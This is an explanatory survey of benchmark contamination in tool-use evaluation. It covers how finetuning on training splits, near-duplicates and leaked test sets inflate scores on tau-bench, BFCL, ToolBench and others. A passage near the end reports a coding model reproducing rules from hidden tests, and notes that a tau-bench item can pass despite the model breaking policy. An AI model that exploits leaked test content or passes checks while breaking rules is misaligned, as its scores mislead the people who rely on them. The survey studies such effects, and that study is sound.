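# Seen and unseen instances in tool-use evaluation: does finetuning on a benchmark's training split inflate scores?

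## Tool-use benchmarks, training splits and the meanings of "seen"

A tool-use benchmark tests how well a language model calls software functions, known as tools. In each test, the model receives a request and a list of tools, and it has to pick the right ones and fill in their arguments correctly. The tools range from live weather services to the order database of a simulated shop. Many benchmarks include a training split, a set of examples that developers may train a model on before scoring it on a separate test split from the same source.

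A model finetuned on a benchmark's training split often scores higher on that benchmark. It may have memorized training examples, or learned the benchmark's tools and test format. It may also have become better at using tools in general, which is how many leaderboard readers interpret the score. Distinguishing these causes requires knowing what the model was trained on, and the terms for describing that are less settled than they seem.

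### One instance from start to finish

An instance is a single test or training item, consisting of a request, the available tools, and the calls or end state that count as correct. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) show the parts of an instance from their benchmark, usually written tau-bench, set at the customer service desk of an online shop. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the tested model never sees. The customer, Mei Davis, is in debt, sad and very brief. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only make the return or the exchanges, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both figures.

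The tested model works from the customer's messages, a policy document and the descriptions of 15 tools, 7 of which change the shop's database. Each description gives the tool's name and arguments. The tool for returning delivered items, for example, takes an order number, a list of item numbers and a payment method. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei Davis can't have both the return and the exchange she wants. The model has to look up the order, work out that the return saves 54.04 and the exchange 41.64, tell her both figures, get her confirmation, and call the return tool with the right order, item and credit card.

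When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the one the reference call would have produced, and searches the model's replies for the two figures. The instance scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. The model may word its replies freely and make any number of lookups. Yao and colleagues concede that a model can score 1 even if it breaks the policy, for example by returning the bottle without asking for confirmation.

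The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) instead parses the model's call and compares its structure with a reference. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, judged it infeasible to fix one correct answer per request for ToolBench, a benchmark built on live web services, because the services change and a request can be completed well in many ways. They had ChatGPT decide whether a model had completed the request, and its verdicts agreed with those of human annotators 87.1% of the time. A fixed reference is cheaper to use and stricter, but a model can memorise it. A model trained on the Mei Davis task could return the water bottle without comparing any savings.

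### Finetuning, and why benchmarks ship training data

Finetuning is the further training of an existing model, here called the base model, on a chosen set of examples. In supervised finetuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate recorded runs token by token. For instance, in *Learning What vs. Learning How*, Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) had a larger model attempt each training task and trained a smaller one to imitate only the runs that passed the benchmark's check. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts the tasks itself, and the benchmark's check determines the reward for each attempt. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Lee and colleagues drew six attempts per task and favoured those whose reward was above the average of the six.

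SFT needs a training split with worked solutions, and it trains the model on their text, including tool names and argument values. RL needs only requests and a working checker, which is why a benchmark with an automatic check is so easy to train on.

Benchmark developers have released training data for different reasons. In 2023, open models could hardly use tools. Qin and colleagues tested Vicuna and Alpaca, two chat models derived from Meta's LLaMA, and neither completed a single request. They built ToolBench to remedy this and present it primarily as a training set. tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, added its splits later, to support RL. According to the project's documentation, as copied in MLT-OSS's *τ²-Bench*, every domain now has standard training and test tasks, but evaluation runs use the complete task set by default so that results stay comparable with older ones. Anyone who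 trains on the training split and keeps this default will score the model partly on its own training tasks.

### The benchmarks that recur

ToolBench covers 16,464 functions from real web services, grouped into 3,451 tools. They come from RapidAPI, an online marketplace that sorts its services into 49 categories, such as weather. ToolBench's training split is by far the largest among the field's standard benchmarks, with 126,486 requests and solutions, all generated with ChatGPT. StableToolBench, a successor from 2024, replaces the live services with simulated ones so that results can be repeated. It keeps ToolBench's test groups, and *STUN-Bench* (Chakraborty, Trieu and Gupta, 2026) counts six of them, with 765 requests in total. Researchers who want training data for StableToolBench use ToolBench's.

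BFCL tests single calls, several calls at once and multi-turn conversations, as well as whether a model refrains from calling a tool when none fits. According to *BFCL-v4*, a documentation page for the EvalScope evaluation toolkit, the fourth version tests web search, memory and sensitivity to format. Researchers who finetune for BFCL do not all split it the same way. Lee and colleagues made their own split, category by category. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) uses what it describes as released training and evaluation splits, but cautions that related tool behaviour may occur in both. Scores from two models finetuned for BFCL may therefore be based on different held-out items.

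Tau-bench has 115 retail tasks like Mei Davis's and 50 airline tasks, but only retail has separate training tasks. Tau2-bench adds a telecom domain of 114 tasks in which the simulated customer can also call tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025). Its official test split has 40 retail, 20 airline and 40 telecom tasks. If the telecom tasks divide cleanly into training and test, 74 are left for training. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) used 20 of the telecom training tasks. They compared task identifiers rather than relying on the split names, and found no overlap with the 40 test tasks. A newer release, tau3-bench, adds a banking domain and more than 75 task corrections (EvalScope, *tau2 bench*), so scores from different versions are not interchangeable.

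AppWorld simulates nine everyday applications, such as Spotify, Venmo and a phone, which the model operates by writing code. Programmed tests inspect the final state of the applications' data. *ProST* (2025) describes 750 tasks, of which 105 are for training, 60 for validation, 168 for a normal test and 417 for a "challenge" test that requires applications absent from training. More recent papers, including *EMMA* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *ToolCompass* (2026), report 90 training tasks. By either count, the training split is more than a thousand times smaller than ToolBench's, so a developer who trains on it for any length of time will show the model each task many times.

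### The ladder of exposure

Tests vary in how much they have in common with the training data. Suppose a benchmark's training split contains a weather tool, `get_forecast(city, date)`, and in one training instance the user asks whether it will rain in Lisbon on Saturday. The reference call passes Lisbon and the date. The table lists six tests that a model finetuned on this split might face, from most to least familiar.

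| What is new in the test | Example | What a success could be due to |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Will it rain in Lisbon on Saturday?" | Recall of the stored call; the model need not read the tool description |
| The wording | "Do I need an umbrella in Lisbon this Saturday?" | The same recall, set off by the meaning of the request; or ordinary understanding of language |
| The request | "How hot will Nairobi be on Tuesday?" | Memory of the tool's name and arguments, plus the ability to fill them in afresh |
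| The tool | "How high are the waves off Bergen tonight?", with a new tool `sea_state(port, hours_ahead)` | Reading the description; habits from related tools, such as looking for a place and a time |
| The category | "What is 300 euros in yen?", with a currency tool | Reading the description; familiarity with the benchmark's call format, prompt layout and style of request |
| The benchmark | A calendar task in another test suite, which the model must solve by writing code | Skill that carries over; or ability that the base model had all along |

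From here on, a seen instance is one that was in the finetuning data verbatim or as a near copy. The umbrella question is in substance seen too, because it is a semantic duplicate: its wording differs from that of a training item, but learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test question. A search for matching text will miss such duplicates. The Nairobi question and those after it are unseen instances, although the Nairobi question uses a very familiar tool. The condition for an unseen tool is stricter, since no finetuning example may call it, label it as correct or describe it.

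The boundaries between the rows are less clear than they look. "Will it rain in Porto on Saturday?" differs from the Lisbon question by one argument, and whether that makes it a new request is a judgement call. The problem arises in AppWorld because its designers wrote the tasks in small families of variants, which they call scenarios. Few benchmarks make it so simple to check whether a split divides such families, since here it only takes counting. *ExpHarness* (2026) gives 56 scenarios for the normal test and 139 for the challenge test, or three tasks per scenario. At the same rate, the 105 training and 60 validation tasks make 55 more. The total is 250, which is the number of scenarios in the whole benchmark, so no scenario in the test sets can also have tasks in the training or validation sets.

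In every row, a success may also be explained by what the last row spells out, that the base model could answer before any finetuning. A forecast for Nairobi is not a hard request. A success is evidence about finetuning only where the base model fails, or fails more often than the finetuned model.

Failures also need careful interpretation. Lee and colleagues argue that to pass, a model must know both how to solve the task and how to operate the harness, the interface through which it acts. The harness covers the system prompt, the format of calls and the feedback the model receives. Before any finetuning, one small model, Qwen3-4B, scored between about 4% and 36% on a benchmark of tasks with patient records, depending on the harness. Lee and colleagues then finetuned the same model for BFCL's multi-turn conversations. It scored 8.5% on the target harness after training on successful runs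 recorded through other harnesses, 32.5% after practising on the target harness with instructions that spelled out which operations to perform, and 58.8% after both kinds of training.

That result implies that a benchmark's training split partly teaches a model how to operate that benchmark, which the model must know before its other skills can show in its score. So a finetuned model that does badly on a new benchmark may have learned a good deal about using tools but be failing because the call format is unfamiliar.

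### Four uses of the word "seen"

Papers seldom specify which row of the table their results belong to. They use the terms "seen" and "unseen", whose meanings differ between benchmarks.

ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, uses "seen" in the most misleading way. It has 3,553 training tasks, 140 test tasks labelled seen and 134 labelled unseen. All the test tasks are new, including those labelled seen. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two test sets differ in whether the combination of objects and receptacles appeared during training. The task counts in *ALFWorld* (2020) show the same six types of chore in all three sets. Huang and colleagues trained a model on the original tasks with RL, and it succeeded on 81.4% of the seen set and 89.6% of the unseen set. The two sets probably differ somewhat in difficulty, because memorisation could explain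 the gap only if it had made the model worse.

ToolBench can cause the opposite confusion, because one of its test levels is called "unseen instruction" even though its requests call tools from the training data (the Nairobi row). Whether the requests themselves were new depends on what the training data contained. Chakraborty and colleagues found every StableToolBench test request in ToolBench's released pool of generated requests.

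Of these papers, Trajectory2Gym uses "seen" in the sense closest to the everyday one. Tau-bench's airline domain has no separate training tasks, so the paper uses the same 50 tasks to build the training conversations and to evaluate, with fresh dialogues for the evaluation. It calls this a "seen-task" setting and does not present it as generalisation to new tasks. That label is accurate, because the customer may phrase things differently in evaluation but the correct end state is the one from training.

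Chakraborty and colleagues built a test set of "truly unseen" tools, meaning tools absent from both the past requests their system draws on and the training data of their retriever, the component that shortlists tools for the model. They do not claim that the tools are absent from the base model's pretraining data, a vast body of text that may well have included the documentation of popular web services. "Unseen" always means unseen in some particular body of data, so the term is not very informative unless that data is specified.

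How much finetuning inflates a score depends on what the score is used to claim. Suppose a shop plans to run a model on the same 15 tools as tau-bench's retail desk. If the claim is that the model can serve the shop's customers, remembering customers from training inflates the score, but knowing the tools does not, because the shop will use those same tools. Knowing the tools inflates the score too if the claim is that the model can pick up a new tool from its description.

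## The view that training on the training split is fair and new instances are test enough

The most permissive view of fair testing is that developers may train on any benchmark's training split as much as they like, and that a score on new instances is a fair measure of the result, even if the tools and format are familiar.

### Why new requests may be enough

Supervised machine learning has long trained models on one split of a dataset and tested them on new instances from another. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) labels finetuning on the training split "baseline (not contamination)" and finetuning on the test split "cheating". In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training, and they say that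 this "is not a malpractice". A model that has only learned to predict the next word of a text is poorly prepared for answering questions, and much of AI development consists of preparing it better. By the same reasoning, a developer who knows that many users will ask for refunds should include refund requests in the training data. If the model then handles new refund requests better, its score has gone up because it does the job better.

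The case is strongest for agents with a fixed set of tools. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a calendar assistant and a travel agent, which typically have a small, fixed set of functions. A good test set for such an agent has to get its variety from the requests, because unfamiliar tools would test the agent on something it will never have to do.

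A test with familiar tools can still be hard. Greenstein and colleagues describe a function that takes a stock ticker, where generated training data is likely to contain mostly popular tickers such as AAPL. They conjecture that a model may map company names to popular tickers correctly but fail on rare ones. New requests are therefore a good test only if they differ in substance from the training requests.

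### The practice

In *ToolMind Technical Report*, Yang, Le and colleagues (2025) trained on data that included tau-bench's training set and tested on tau-bench. Their dataset has 368,611 samples, each a conversation up to one assistant reply that the model learns to produce. Tau-bench's training set supplies 12,882 of them, about 3.5%. The report lists it by name with six other public datasets. Another 163,180 samples come from conversations that language models generated with simulated tools. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores, in per cent, before finetuning and after finetuning on different parts of the data.

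| Test | Before | Generated data only | Public data only, including tau-bench's training set | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench retail | 35.65 | 42.61 | 51.30 | 57.39 |
| tau-bench airline | 36.00 | 42.00 | 46.00 | 36.00 |
| tau2-bench retail | 43.86 | 42.98 | 57.89 | 59.65 |
| tau2-bench airline | 32.00 | 42.00 | 44.00 | 48.00 |
| tau2-bench telecom | 28.07 | 31.58 | 24.56 | 31.58 |
| BFCL-v4 | 42.21 | 46.87 | 45.88 | 46.92 |

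Retail is the only tau-bench domain with separate training tasks, and it shows the most consistent gains, mostly from the public data. On telecom, which tau-bench does not include, the model trained on public data alone did slightly worse than the untrained one, by four tasks out of 114. Training on retail tasks therefore seems to have helped mainly in retail, although a larger model, Qwen3-14B, improved more on tau-bench's airline tasks (from 28 to 46) than on its retail tasks (from 49.56 to 60). The airline gain amounts to only nine tasks out of 50. The comparison doesn't separate tau-bench's training set from the other six public datasets, so the effect of that training set alone is unknown.

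Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *GENESISFUNC*, went further and took 1,000 tools from the evaluation set of BFCL itself. They had language models write 4,500 new dialogues around these tools and finetuned Qwen3-8B on the dialogues. They disclose this and call BFCL "in-domain", and they use two other tool-use benchmarks, API-Bank and ACEBench, as out-of-domain tests. They defend the shared tools because, they say, no BFCL request or answer entered the training data, so the model had to handle new requests and new combinations of arguments. In a further run, they added ACEBench's tools to those from BFCL.

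| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B before finetuning | Trained with BFCL's tools | Trained with BFCL's and ACEBench's tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 83.20 | 88.55 | 87.89 |
| API-Bank | 55.56 | 64.79 | 65.11 |
| ACEBench | 70.79 | 78.64 | 81.87 |

When trained with only BFCL's tools, the model gained 5.4 points on BFCL, 9.2 on API-Bank and 7.9 on ACEBench. BFCL left less room for improvement, and the order reverses when gains are measured by the share of errors removed, with 32% on BFCL, 27% on ACEBench and 21% on API-Bank. By either measure, most of the benefit did not depend on training with the benchmark's own tools. Some of it did, since ACEBench rose another 3.2 points when its tools were added to the training pool. API-Bank barely changed in that run, so the extra training data alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Those 3.2 points matter to a company with a fixed catalogue of tools, but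 anyone measuring how well the model handles new tools should exclude them.

This defence is weaker for simple tools, which support only a few kinds of request. A language model writing new requests for such a tool could easily produce semantic duplicates of test items it has not seen. To rule that out, a developer has to compare the new requests with the test set.

Several developers now report both in-domain and out-of-domain tests. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) uses 1,500 requests from ToolBench's training split for SFT and 800 for RL. It reports StableToolBench as the in-domain test and TMDB and ToolHop as out-of-domain tests. *ToolSmith* (2026), which generates tools for agents that search with images, uses the training splits of three datasets to find out what the agents cannot yet do. It then tests on the same datasets'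 test splits and on ten other benchmarks. In-domain results are only as reliable as the split between training and test data. This is a concern for StableToolBench because Chakraborty and colleagues found all of its test requests in ToolBench's released pool.

### Evidence that the gains carry over

The view would be much less attractive if training on a benchmark produced only shallow generalisation, meaning gains on new instances of that benchmark but not on related benchmarks. In three studies, finetuned models also improved on outside benchmarks, although these gains are harder to interpret than they look.

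In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) built a benchmark from 3,571 web services in 40 countries, with requests in 29 languages. They assigned 15,790 tasks to training and 1,750 to testing, and divided the data by service so that many of the test services would be new to the model. On this test, finetuning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for picking the right tools from 53.2 to 97.8, and its precision in filling in the calls by 47.9 points.

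On three outside benchmarks, the same measure rose by 10.2 points (Nexus Raven), 17.8 (Seal-Tools) and 9.9 (Tool-Alpaca), between a fifth and two fifths of the gain on the benchmark's own test. Learning to write valid calls explains little of that gain, because the model already produced the required format 96.65% of the time before finetuning. The remaining difference between the gains on the benchmark's own test and on the outside ones could come from knowing the benchmark's conventions, or from the outside benchmarks being different tests with different room for improvement.

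In *ToolVQA*, Yin, Lei and Liu (2025) finetuned LLaVA-7B, a model that takes both text and images, on 21,105 generated examples of questions about images. The examples used ten tools, including text recognition, web search and a calculator. They then tested the model on five outside benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on TextVQA, 4.2 on TallyQA and 8.6 on InfoSeek, which they class as "seen tools, unseen queries". It rose by 21.2 points on GTA and 18.4 on TEMPLAMA, which they class as "unseen tools".

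The larger gains on unseen tools may come from learning to call tools at all, rather than from a better grasp of them, because the untrained model could hardly make a call. On ToolVQA's test set, all 9,684 of the untrained model's tool calls failed, and it scored 1.17% with tools but 8.57% without them. The finetuned model scored 18.8% with tools. Learning to make a valid call would help on any benchmark that requires one. Yin and colleagues caution that a model can learn the call format and the choice of tool by memorising patterns. The finetuned model was still weak at choosing arguments and at using what the tools returned.

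Greenstein and colleagues compared training sets by finetuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on their own 1,793 examples and on samples of the same size from ToolACE and APIGen, two public collections of generated tool calls. They tested each model on examples from the datasets it had not trained on. On APIGen's data, the model trained on their examples scored 73.2% and the ToolACE model 69.0%. On ToolACE's data, the model trained on their examples scored 67.0% and the APIGen model 63.2%. On their own, more varied data, the ToolACE and APIGen models scored only 46.8% and 48.8%. The datasets draw on a shared pool of functions, so these results reflect performance on unfamiliar requests at least as much as on unfamiliar tools. They support the condition on the view because they show that a model can do well on one set of new requests and badly on a more varied one.

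All three models also took BFCL's tests of single-turn calls, none of which were in their training data. The model trained on Greenstein and colleagues' data scored 85.2%, the one trained on ToolACE 77.8% and the one trained on APIGen 77.1%, against 38.3% for the untrained model. This gain of about 40 points on an outside benchmark would be the best evidence in this section if the untrained model's score were reliable, but Xu and colleagues report 84.0% for the same model on this part of BFCL. The two studies use somewhat different mixes of tests, but their scores also differ within single categories. When the untrained model had to pick one function out of several, it scored 53.0% in Greenstein and colleagues' study and 95.0% in Xu and colleagues'. Much of the apparent gain therefore probably comes from how Greenstein and colleagues prompted the untrained model or parsed its output. The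 differences between the three finetuned models are more trustworthy, since all three had the same setup.

### Finetuned and untrained models on the same leaderboard

The main objection to this view is that the scores can mislead when models are compared. Xu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scores 93.31% on BFCL's expert-written single-turn tests, while they list 83.88% for GPT-4o, a much larger general model. The smaller model was trained on dialogues about the tools in those tests, and GPT-4o may not have been. On ACEBench, whose tools were not in the finetuning data, GPT-4o leads by 85.10% to 78.64%, although the smaller model also leads on API-Bank. A reader who saw only the BFCL scores could easily conclude that the smaller model was better at using tools in general.

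Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how large such effects can be, using 56 models from the period before tool use became a standard test. Their benchmarks were MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They modelled a benchmark's accuracy A as

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here C is pretraining compute, c is the compute at which scores begin to rise above chance, r is the score from guessing, and ε is noise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones at equal compute. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then finetuned every model on the same task-related data, and the advantage shrank to half a point on both. The newer models had apparently been better prepared for the tests. As a check, they produced a similar advantage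 by finetuning only the older models, and it disappeared once all the models had the same finetuning.

This doesn't mean that developers should abstain from training on the training split. Abstaining would make their models worse at common tasks, and nobody could verify it. The usual reply is that developers should disclose what they trained on. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, called on developers to publish their training data or statistics on its overlap with public test sets. Only 9 of the 30 models they examined came with either. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) is a good recent example of disclosure. It reports that no task or grader from its external benchmarks entered training, but that the training collection reused some tool descriptions and server code from one of them, Toolathlon.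 It therefore claims only a difference between the base model and the trained one under matched conditions.

Readers can use disclosure to judge which comparisons to distrust, but it doesn't correct the scores. Disclosing overlap between instances also isn't enough. Xu and colleagues report zero overlap with BFCL's instances, even though they took every training tool from BFCL. And a developer who finetunes someone else's model can usually disclose only the finetuning data, not the base model's pretraining data.

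Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' remedy is to give every model the same task-specific finetuning before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, did this for 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well the benchmarks agreed. It is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With the finetuning, the average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, that means two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of pairs instead of 76%. LM-Harmony is a working leaderboard based on this method. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, the method leads to a single stable outcome in which the ranking reflects the models' underlying quality. Current benchmarks have no stable outcome, meaning that some developer can always gain by changing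 strategy.

Unlike an ordinary leaderboard, equal finetuning shows which model would be best after further training. That helps a team that plans to finetune but not one that will use a model as released. The result can also depend on the training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that, on reasoning tasks, the same base model can score very differently depending on the finetuning dataset, and that some benchmarks have no suitable training set. None of the 24 benchmarks in the ranking study tests tool use, and tool-use benchmarks without a suitable training set are easy to find. For tau-bench's airline domain, for example, someone would have to write the training tasks first.

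## The view that seen instances must be scored apart because models memorise them

On a stricter view, developers may also train on the training split, but seen and unseen instances must be scored separately. A model may solve a seen instance by recalling a stored answer, which is no evidence that it could handle a new request.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 74 of tau2-bench's telecom tasks and then scores it on all 114, which is the default. The model solves 67 of its training tasks and 20 of the 40 test tasks, so its pooled score is 87 out of 114, or 76%. A model that solved 76% of each group would get the same score but would be far more useful to a customer with a new problem.

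### Memorising an answer and exploiting it

A model can memorise an answer without scoring any better. If the base model could already call `get_forecast` correctly for Lisbon, memorising that call adds nothing to its score. The model may also fail to recall a memorised answer during the test, for example because the prompt has a different format.

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, separated the two effects in an experiment on BERT, a small language model trained to fill in masked words. They split a test set at random and planted one half, with its correct labels, in the Wikipedia text used to pretrain the model. They then finetuned the model on the benchmark's training set and tested it on both halves. Because the split was random, the halves should have been about equally hard, so a clearly higher score on the planted half had to come from having seen it.

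They measured memorisation before finetuning, as the difference between the halves in how often the model filled in the right label, and exploitation after finetuning, as the difference in task accuracy. On a benchmark of sentences with five possible sentiment labels, 200 planted copies produced 60 points of memorisation and almost 40 of exploitation. With 100 copies and much more Wikipedia text, the model showed 15 points of memorisation but less than 1 of exploitation. When the planted items came early in pretraining, exploitation reached 17 points and exceeded the measured memorisation, so a model can benefit from an item it fails to recite.

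Magar and Schwartz planted their items in the pretraining data, so their figures don't carry over directly to finetuning, where the model sees the items last and often many times. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, studied how the two stages interact in models of up to 4 billion parameters. They pretrained the models on a further 25 billion tokens, inserting five copies of the test sets of GSM8K and MBPP (short programming tasks) early on. By the end of this pretraining, the contaminated models had little or no advantage over clean ones. After finetuning on the benchmarks' training splits, which contained no test items, the contaminated models regained an advantage of more than 2 points in all but one comparison. With SFT, the advantage appeared only on the contaminated benchmarks, while with RL a smaller advantage also appeared on clean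 tests of the same skills.

So even when a training split is clean, finetuning on it can raise the test score partly by making the model more likely to give test answers that the base model had already memorised. The effect was small, and the reported error margins don't include variation between training runs.

Scores inflate more when a model has seen more copies of the test questions. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that scores were inflated by about 1 point on questions a model had seen 4 times and by 19 points on those it had seen 144 times. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained small models on up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Up to ten copies made little difference, but about 100 brought scores close to the maximum. When they reworded the problems or changed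 the numbers, scores fell to the level of models that had not been trained on the test set, which solved almost none of the problems.

Exploitation also depended on how the model produced its answers. When heavily contaminated models sampled at random from the likely next words instead of always taking the most likely one, their scores fell by a factor of up to 40, although the stored solutions were the same. Scores fell more on problems with long solutions than on those with short ones. None of these experiments involved tools, but they suggest that a model could exploit a memorised BFCL call of a few dozen tokens more easily than a memorised tau-bench conversation.

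### Repeated questions and newly written ones

Few researchers can plant test items, so most comparisons sort or replace the items of an existing benchmark. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined three sets of factual questions with random splits and no exact duplicates. Annotators took 1,000 test questions from each set and looked for training questions with the same meaning and answer. They found a match for 27.5% to 33.6%, usually one that differed by only a word or two. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, one of the three sets.

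| System | All test questions | Question repeated | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder, which looks up documents | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B, which answers without documents | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, a smaller model without documents | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

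About a third of these test questions were repeats, and they account for roughly 22 of BART's 26.5 points. The program that only copied answers did as well as BART. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of memory, though, because the questions were not grouped at random. Lewis and colleagues expected common answers, such as countries and public figures, to be rarer among the questions with new answers, which could make those questions harder for any system.

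Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) took more care to match difficulty in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Annotators who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones. Two models that predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

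Some later models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models of 2024 showed almost no difference. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a drop did not mean that a model could only recite memorised answers. Models that were more likely to generate the GSM8K test text tended to drop further, but the correlation was only 0.36, and memory of the test set did not explain the whole drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had collected training data resembling the benchmark, or had chosen the final version of a model by its benchmark score.

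*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on 89 familiar programming tasks with their scores on versions that have changed requirements or starting code. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of that drop could be because the changed tasks are harder.

The paper's evidence from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, is more direct. While Kimi-K3.1-Pro was solving 63 of these tasks, its responses on 9 included what appeared to be rules from the hidden tests, although neither its instructions nor the tool outputs contained them. Its predecessor's responses included such rules on 1 task. When the researchers prompted the newer model to list its instructions for a task on choral harmony, its response included four vocal ranges that only the hidden test specified.

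### A case in which separate scores cleared the finetuning

Separate scores can also be evidence against memorisation. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), Woodward, Gao and colleagues finetuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 1,000 generated physics problems. They took two of their test sets from public textbooks, courses and papers, which the base model may have seen in pretraining. The third, TPBench, is private. The table shows the average percentage of successful attempts.

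| Test set | Problems | Before finetuning | After RL | Gain from RL | Gain from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and courses (public) | 480 | 8.8 | 14.4 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| Papers (public) | 333 | 19.1 | 25.0 | 5.9 | 0.4 |
| TPBench (private) | 57 | 25.7 | 31.4 | 5.7 | 3.3 |

If finetuning had mainly helped the model recall solutions it had read, scores should have risen more on the public sets than on TPBench, because the model had no stored TPBench solutions. Answers the base model could already recall count in both the before and after scores, so they do not affect the gain. The gains from RL were almost equal, and SFT helped most on the private set. Woodward and colleagues therefore doubt that contamination was a main cause of their results.

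The near-equality is imprecise. The reported spreads imply that the RL gain on TPBench is uncertain by about 2 points, counting only variation between attempts at the same 57 problems. An advantage as small as the one Kocyigit and Yildirim found could go undetected. The starting scores also differ, so the RL gain is 64% of the starting score on the textbook problems but 22% on TPBench. Even if the gain is genuine, the base model's scores on the public sets may include recalled answers.

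### How test items get into finetuning

Most leaks happen without anyone deliberately adding test items to the training data. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) review several ways this can happen and reproduce some of them in small prediction tasks. A leak can occur when items from the same source fall on both sides of a split. In one of their tasks, each value to predict is the sum of a predictable part, an offset specific to an entity such as a user, and noise. If the same users appear in training and test, a program can look up their offsets, which it can't do for new users. In a tool-use benchmark, the entity could be a customer whose orders feature in several tasks.

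Near-duplicates allow a similar shortcut, but no shared label identifies them. The training data may contain a paraphrase of a test item, as in Lewis and colleagues' question sets, or a request that differs from it by one argument. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds two less obvious forms of leakage: the source document for a test question, and later discussions of the benchmark.

Test items can also enter the training data as part of a larger dataset. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in the RL data of Olmo 3. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error. Generated data is harder to check. Woodward and colleagues point out that the model that wrote their training problems may have memorised the public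 sources of their test sets and passed on some of their content.

A developer can overfit even a test set that never enters the training data, by repeatedly choosing between models according to their scores on it. Prasad and colleagues demonstrate this with labels that are independent coin flips, so a model can beat 50% by more than chance variation only by fitting those particular labels. The effect can be large on small test sets. Suppose a developer runs ten equally good models on tau2-bench's 40 telecom test tasks, and each model has an independent 50% chance of passing each task. On average, the best of the ten will score about 12 percentage points above its true level. Versions saved during the same training run are more alike, so choosing among them would usually inflate the score less.

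### Whether the unseen instances are clean

The view depends on a clean unseen group. If that group contains items the model has in fact seen, its score rises, the difference between the groups shrinks, and memorisation looks less important than it is. Lewis and colleagues' random splits contained no exact duplicates, yet close to a third of the test questions were near-repeats of training questions. Filters don't solve the problem, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that no single standard method removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates they had identified. Contamination experiments also need a clean unseen group, and *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) describes extensive filtering of near-duplicate questions within the benchmarks themselves.

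The base model may also have seen the test items before finetuning began. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* let four public base models continue writing after they had answered a test question, and counted how many other items from the same test set they reproduced with their answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K and 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Anyone who finetunes this model and sorts test items by the finetuning data alone will label as "unseen" many items that the model can already recite.

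The paper recalculates each model's average over 20 benchmarks with no credit for reproduced items. ERNIE's average falls from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last of the four models. This correction is harsh because the model might have solved many of those items anyway. Scoring the reproduced items separately gives a very different impression. The published GSM8K figures imply that ERNIE solved about 92% of the items it reproduced and 86% of the rest. Memory may have added little, or many of the remaining items may also have leaked without the model reproducing them word for word, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

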